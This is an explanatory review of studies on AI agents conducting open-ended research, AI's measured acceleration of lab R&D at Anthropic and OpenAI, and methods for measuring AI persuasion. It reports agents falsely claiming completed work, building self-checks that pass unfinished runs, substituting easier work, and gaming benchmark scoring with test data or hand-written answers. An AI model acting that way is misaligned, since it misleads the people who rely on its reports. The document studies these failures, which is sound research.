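A research project involves harder decisions than running a simulated vending machine, which takes thousands of easy ones. The researcher has to choose an approach, run experiments, notice when they aren't producing anything useful, start again if necessary and report truthfully what happened. Several groups have asked agents to do all of this alone. The results are hard to grade because new research questions have no known answers to check against.

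### Grading a project that has no answer key

The simplest solution is to choose a project that aims to improve a number, such as the accuracy of a program that recognises minerals in photographs, so that software can measure success. But this leaves out research in which the scientist must first decide what counts as success.

Another solution is to send the finished paper to a conference whose reviewers don't know that an AI wrote it. The AI system AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence because conference reviewing depends heavily on chance. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee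 would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Two recent studies rely instead on scientists who know the particular question well. In one, the scientists state in advance what a successful paper must achieve, and in the other they review the finished paper.

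### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 research directions from 10 scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each direction extends one of the scientist's own papers in a way that, as far as the scientist knows, nobody has published. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent can do all the work on a computer. About half of the directions have no single number to improve. For example, in one, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless, and has to decide which experiments would show this.

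The scientists also set the conditions for success, all of which the agents see before they start. In one project, the agent has to invent a better method of choosing which measurement to take next. For the best result, the method must reach the final accuracy of two existing methods with at most half as many measurements, on at least four of five test problems. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts.

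The conditions fall into three groups. Integrity requires, for instance, that every number in the paper matches the logs of the experiments. Completeness requires all the requested files and records, and sufficiency requires the results the scientist asked for. These are minimum conditions, so a paper could meet all of them and still be uninteresting.

Nine models each attempted all 15 projects, with internet access, no time limit and, for six projects, eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs). If an agent stopped before it judged its work complete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none met every condition for sufficiency. Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient grading, in which a paper passes a group of conditions if it meets at least 90% of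 them.

| Model | Integrity, all conditions | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% | Average share of project-specific conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
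| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44–53% |

The strict grading exaggerates how far the best agents are from success. If a rubric has 30 conditions and an agent has an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 30 only 0.5% of the time. Even a careful scientist with a 97% chance of meeting each condition would meet all 30 in only about 40% of projects. The lenient grading largely avoids this problem, but even under it GPT-6 Astra reached the scientific standard in only 4 of 15 projects.

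The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not. A mismatch may be mere carelessness, but a false claim of completed work would be a serious matter for a human author. GPT-6 Astra made such false claims in 1 of its 15 papers, and Kimi K3 in 12.

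The judge found missing or inadequate files and records in 128 papers, but found that only 83 missed scientific targets. The other 52 may contain useful results, but a scientist would have to check the work before relying on it.

No person has carried out these projects, so there is no human baseline. People's papers do not always match their code either, and few researchers keep every record that these rubrics require. The results show that agents cannot yet meet a scientist's written requirements without supervision, but not how often a good doctoral student would meet them.

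### How reliable the AI judge is

GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model, also graded all the papers. It assessed each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if the model judged it met at least three times. In a separate check of 52 papers, it gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Consistent grades can still be wrong, so Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists to read anonymous AI papers that followed up their own work.

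The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. The scientists also listed 133 major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of the ones covered. It did worse on scientific quality and impact, where the rubrics covered 75% of the criticisms and the judge agreed on 64% of those, so it reproduced only about half of them overall. For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had led to the new method, but the judge gave the paper full credit for discussing that work.

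This check measures how often the judge misses a fault that a scientist sees. It is a weaker measure of how often the judge fails a paper for something the scientist would have accepted. It also cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra favours its own work, because the papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI reviewers that work without such a rubric also focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do, according to earlier research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

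### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, ran the two trials that the pair list among their work. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

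For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for GPUs and full access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better beforehand, with a median of 30%.

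The agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators expected. Most collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors, but the agents repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents then abandoned those hypotheses after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use.

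An AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents that wrote the papers responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. It is unclear how well the AI reviewer can judge papers, because both of these were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

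Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on 30% of such questions would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, and even one that succeeded on 78% would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The trials are better evidence of why the agents failed, because the researchers read the complete logs. Many of the same faults appeared when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions in a different harness.

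The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They add that AI research might speed up even if agents cannot complete open-ended projects, and companies such as Anthropic try to measure that acceleration directly.

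### Projects with a number to improve

Agents do better when software can score each attempt. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The agents scored higher under short time limits, but the experts gained more from extra hours and scored higher under long limits.

Human experts no longer outperform agents on every long task. Kirgis and colleagues list later experiments in which agents beat a human baseline, for example at speeding up the training of a small language model. In another experiment, agents working over a long period found better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, although the comparison with humans was limited. All of these tasks are scored automatically.

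Two newer benchmarks use problems from the natural sciences. *NatureBench* (2026) consists of 90 tasks based on papers in Nature-family journals. The agent receives the problem and the data but not the paper's method, and has four hours and at most one GPU to match the published score. For a measure on which higher is better, the relative gap is

g = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

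and the sign is reversed when lower is better. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published score on 43 of the 90 tasks. On 16 tasks (17.8%) it won clearly, with g above 0.1.

The second figure may understate the agent's ability. If a published method already scores 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1, even a perfect result gives a g of only 0.05. But the design also helps the agents by letting them submit many times and see their test scores after each attempt.

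In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the original paper and had to copy its method. It came within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on only 30 tasks, although it had matched or beaten the published score on 33 without the paper. So a lack of original ideas cannot be the only obstacle, and four hours on modest hardware is often not enough even for a known method.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) introduces AGENT4SCI, in which an agent starts from the best published model and has 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve it. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of the four agents tested improved the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%, but over half of its total gain came from two benchmarks, and its median gain was 5.6%.

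Most of these gains came from standard engineering, such as larger models and better training schedules. For instance, Claude nearly doubled the score for detecting cones in images of Mars by switching to a more suitable detection program. *NatureBench* similarly reports that agents succeeded mainly by turning scientific problems into familiar prediction tasks. A better detector is still useful to scientists, but improving its accuracy does not necessarily teach anyone more about Mars.

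### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Researchers have also tested the first step of a project, coming up with an idea, on its own. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 specialists in natural language processing to write one research idea each. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote both sets of ideas in one style, and 79 specialists reviewed them without knowing which ones the AI had written. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

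The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so (about 5%) to find the best. The specialists had ten days and received $300, with bonuses for the top five ideas. Most were doctoral students, and they may have kept their best ideas for themselves, so the study did not compare the AI with the most original scientists in the field.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea within a preferred topic, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

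| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas lost their advantage on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and random assignment makes it unlikely that better researchers or a selection of overrated ideas caused the difference. This shows that experts overrated the AI's ideas when judging only written proposals. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance when each project counts once.

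Both studies used a model from June 2024, so they are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The warning about ratings probably applies to newer models too. A proposal can sound original because nobody has tried it, and it may be untried because it doesn't work.

### Why the agents fail

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 projects to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised a problem but did not go back to fix it, and in 21, it replaced the required work with something easier.

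Claude Fable 5 showed the first fault when it planned to test four families of functions at two settings but wrote a program that scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that everything was finished, but based the check on the first program's schedule instead of the original plan. The check therefore reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

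Errors like this seem to reflect a lack of ability, and newer models make fewer of them. In *Into the Unknown*, four Claude models used the same harness. The three older ones never passed on integrity, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4 of 15 projects. In OpenAI's harness, the number of projects that passed rose from 6 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 with GPT-6 Astra. The harness cannot explain these gains, but it is unclear whether the newer models were better at research or just had more training in careful reporting.

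Changing an agent's instructions can also improve its results. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents short written instructions for finding ideas and managing experiments, along with an hourly reminder to ask whether an expert in the field would be interested in the current work. Claude Opus 4.6's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and its median gain from 5.6% to about 8.5%. In a task on electrical power networks, it began to use the physical laws of circuits, which it evidently already knew, instead of only adjusting the training.

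Instructions worked less well on the open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend longer exploring, but the agents acknowledged the rule and later ignored it. When they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, it changed many rules without solving the main problems. METR's judgement tasks show a similar weakness when agents have no automatic score to track their progress.

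Training may also be part of the cause, because a model under reinforcement learning might learn to produce work that only looks finished to a grader. None of these studies tests that explanation directly, but they show that test conditions affect how agents behave. In a pilot for AGENT4SCI, agents gamed the scoring on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using test data or writing in the final answers by hand. The researchers then kept the test data away from the agents and audited every run, and the auditors found no more cheating.

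Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 failed on integrity in all 15 of its projects, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the same model to misrepresent its results. The two groups used different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Lee and colleagues also penalised careless mismatches. The conditions differed too. In the trials by Kirgis and colleagues, a main agent was told to double-check its assistants, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the paper. It could also report a negative finding, whereas Lee and colleagues' benchmark set fixed targets. Researchers could test whether such targets encourage false claims by giving one model the same project with and without them.

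Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. They gave groups of agents access to papers and software and told them to make useful progress on a topic or a whole field. Within weeks the agents had written paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Their agents could also pursue any results they could reach, while the agents in *Into the Unknown* had to produce the results a scientist had requested.

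## AI's contribution to research in working laboratories

Few laboratories leave a whole project to an AI agent. Researchers usually hand over parts of the work, such as writing a program or watching a training run. This work has no fixed task or answer key, so estimates of how much AI contributes have to rely on company records, staff surveys, the rate at which products improve or the history of a particular discovery.

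### Four measures and how they mislead

The simplest measure is the share or amount of some output that AI produces. According to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. Suppose, as a simple model, that research output is proportional to

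(code)ᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

where a is the weight of coding. If a is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code only doubles the output. If half of the new code is padding, the gain falls to about 1.6 times. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, but he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

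Another measure is how much AI speeds up a team, which requires knowing how fast the team would have worked without it. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI, although they believed it was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). A later experiment failed because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks these refusals probably made the measured speed-up too low, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

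Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These answers can be consistent, since people also use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the 2025 experiment in mind.

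Companies can also record the length of the tasks their agents complete in daily work, but the result depends on which tasks people choose to give them. At OpenAI, agents succeed at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. An equal mix would give a success rate of 52%. If researchers made four monitoring requests for every coding request, the rate would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved.

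When a discovery is credited to an AI system, people have usually chosen the problem, supplied the data and recognised which answer was worth testing. Even a real discovery can therefore be wrongly credited to the system, which makes it less direct evidence of the system's ability than it appears.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation of AI's effect on research took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR, which conducted it, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not test those models. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, according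 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

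The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

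The estimate also depends on how slow Anthropic was before. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic spent part of the past year catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of everyone. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. But estimates based only on released models may miss a recent acceleration. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure for Anthropic is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released.

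METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the rise, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. Using AI would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the rate has instead risen to 1.3 or 3, METR's outer values, using AI would make progress about 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast.

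The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other explanations remain. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result, and the extra experiments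 are probably less promising than the ones the researcher would have run anyway.

Most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

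### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

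Zvi infers that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders cannot tell how much the redacted material should change the estimate.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The measurements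 are too rough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03, so the company has a lot of room to decide whether it has crossed a sharp threshold.

### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This is compatible with METR's finding about autonomous contributions if Claude leads many routine pieces of work but few of the most important ones. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the score would be too high if they tend to overrate an AI's role.

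Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over to Claude as the first quarter of the work was. That assumption is doubtful because people normally delegate the easiest work first, although better models could make up for the added difficulty.

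OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition describes a junior role and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

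OpenAI reported in November that agents' success rate without help doubled between March and October on tasks it estimated would take a person two to four hours, and more than doubled on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

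### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

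Both figures use an 80% success level, but the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program marks them, while OpenAI's come from daily work, where requests can be ambiguous and tools can fail. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for this. METR's task lengths also assume a generally skilled programmer, and he notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce his factor of 33 to about three.

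The models' dates also make the right factor uncertain in both directions. A factor of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours, which nobody measured. Naam calculated it from newer models' scores on the capabilities index, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for a model from early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, but it probably understates the gap because the model is older than October's agents.

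His argument about slow growth depends heavily on the 80% level. The table is based on OpenAI's published success rates, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint and the kind of curve METR uses drawn through the two points.

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
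| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew by only 30%. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and 16 minutes is far below the range of the data, but the calculation shows how the same agents can appear to improve quickly or slowly depending on which horizon is used. They improved a lot on longer tasks, while their reliability on short ones hardly changed.

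The same curve gives about a 17% chance of success on a task that takes three eight-hour days. OpenAI's research intern can therefore complete some tasks of that length, as the company claims, but a researcher who assigned one should usually expect to step in. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean that agents can reliably do several hours of real work, but his factor of 33 is much less certain.

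### The disputed enzyme discovery

AI companies have good data about their own research, but that research is mostly on software. In the natural sciences, the evidence is mainly individual discoveries, and the credit for them can be hard to divide.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is correct, Claude could have helped with the discovery but did not make it independently.

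The result would be evidence of expert-level insight, even though the data were the scientists' own, if Claude saw something they had missed for four years rather than just saving them some time by completing a nearly finished explanation. To tell which happened, one would need to know what the group gave Claude, what Claude proposed that the group had not already found or suspected, and who designed the experiments that confirmed the proposal.

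### Hypotheses from Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), proposes hypotheses for people to test. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. Some AI agents then suggest explanations or experiments, and others criticise them. The system ranks the proposals by comparing them in pairs and refines the best.

Laboratory experiments have confirmed several suggestions made by Google's AI co-scientist. Some existing drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells, and drugs aimed at its proposed targets for liver fibrosis worked in small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue. These results are early, since many drugs that work on cells fail in patients. Specialists also helped choose which leukaemia drugs to test, so they share the credit for those results.

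In the best-known case, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. The DNA gets packed into a shell and then acquires tails from different viruses, which let it enter different bacteria. After two days, Google's AI co-scientist ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

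Penadés's group spent years on its experiments and the co-scientist took two days, but the comparison is misleading because the co-scientist produced only the hypothesis, while the group also had to show that it was true. The group had published a paper in 2023 showing that this DNA takes tails from viruses, so the new step was to see that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. That step is still useful, and the group had not thought of it at first.

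None of these confirmations shows how the system compares with scientists. That would require asking specialists for hypotheses on the same problems and testing both sets in the laboratory, without telling the experimenters which hypotheses came from the system. Rating the written hypotheses would not be enough, because reviewers in computer science overrated AI ideas before other researchers carried them out.

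### A randomised trial with novices

One laboratory trial did have a control group, but it tested beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet, and they attempted a series of standard biology tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

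Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It does not rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people finished the series that the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points either way. Newer models may also explain procedures better or recognise more mistakes from photographs. Experienced scientists might gain more than beginners, because they can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills that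 written instructions teach poorly.

### Speeding up experts and replacing them

AI can make a team much faster even if it could not do any of the team's projects alone. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that a researcher with agents produces as much as about 1.7 researchers without them. The estimate is based on a hypothetical choice rather than measured output, and the remaining researchers would still direct the work.

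AI may already substitute for some of the help researchers get from colleagues. In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The respondents were comparing assistants, so their answers do not show that the model could replace the researcher who gives the instructions.

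The origin of ideas is more relevant to whether AI can surpass leading scientists. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

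These recollections may be biased, because researchers have reasons to value their own part and a good idea often emerges gradually from a conversation. But they are consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic that people still made the most important contributions. One OpenAI researcher claimed to be better than the models at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last long.

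## How persuasion is measured

Most of the good evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments, run in paid online surveys, that compare people who talked to an AI with a control group. Being able to make this comparison makes persuasion easier to study than scientific discovery, where people have to reconstruct who thought of what before they can credit a scientist or a model.

### The standard experiment

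Each participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to a treatment group, in which a persuader argues for the statement, or to a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none at all. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The percentage-point effect is

effect = (treatment group's average afterwards) − (control group's average afterwards)

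Suppose both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 52. The effect is 9 points. The treatment group rose by 11, but 2 of those points would probably have come without any persuasion, because people change their answers when they think about a question twice. The 9 points are an average, so everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot. A 9-point effect also does not mean that 9% of participants changed sides, since someone who moves from 10 to 19 still disagrees.

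Adjusting for people's first rating makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 28 points, the margin of error without the adjustment is about 2.5 points either way. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment reduces the margin to about 1.5 points.

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their planned analysis before they collect the data. Without this plan, they could try many comparisons and report only the best one. Even if an AI had no effect, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

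Participants who realise what the persuader wants may move their rating to be polite, and comparison with a neutral conversation cannot remove this bias. A follow-up survey weeks later reduces the pressure to be polite and shows whether the change lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

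### Ratings, AI judges and Reddit percentiles

Some studies only ask readers how persuasive a text seems. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, participants rated messages written by people and by GPT-4. They preferred the AI's messages on some themes and the human ones on others, such as the convenience of vaccination. The study did not measure whether readers became more willing to be vaccinated. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overstate real persuasion, partly because people give the answers they think are expected.

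An AI judge is cheaper still, but when Anthropic tried one in 2024, its scores did not correlate well with human judgements. A judge trained on measured changes of opinion can do better. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.3 points, but the gain for leading commercial models was only about 0.6 points.

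OpenAI's best-known persuasion test used the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Models wrote replies to these posts, and raters scored both the models' replies and human ones. A model's percentile was the probability that a random reply from the model would score higher than a random human reply. The January 2025 system card for o3-mini placed OpenAI's leading models between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

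These percentiles are based on raters' scores of the arguments. The test did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, so the percentiles do not show that the models were better persuaders than 80% to 90% of people. A reply at the 85th percentile might change many more minds than an average one, or hardly any more. The human replies also came from forum users, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could beat a trained debater.

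### Results against ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Each participant defended an assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details.

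With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%, compared with a human who lacked them. In pairs where one persuader did better than the other, GPT-4 was therefore ahead

1.81/(1 + 1.81) = 64%

of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 72%. Without the details, its lead over humans could have been due to chance.

*Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 did not do significantly better with personal details than without them (p = 0.07). Because of a calculation error, the original paper had reported a significant difference, which supported many readers' conclusion that personalisation made GPT-4 persuasive. The personalised version still outperformed humans, but the experiment cannot show how much of that lead came from the personal details.

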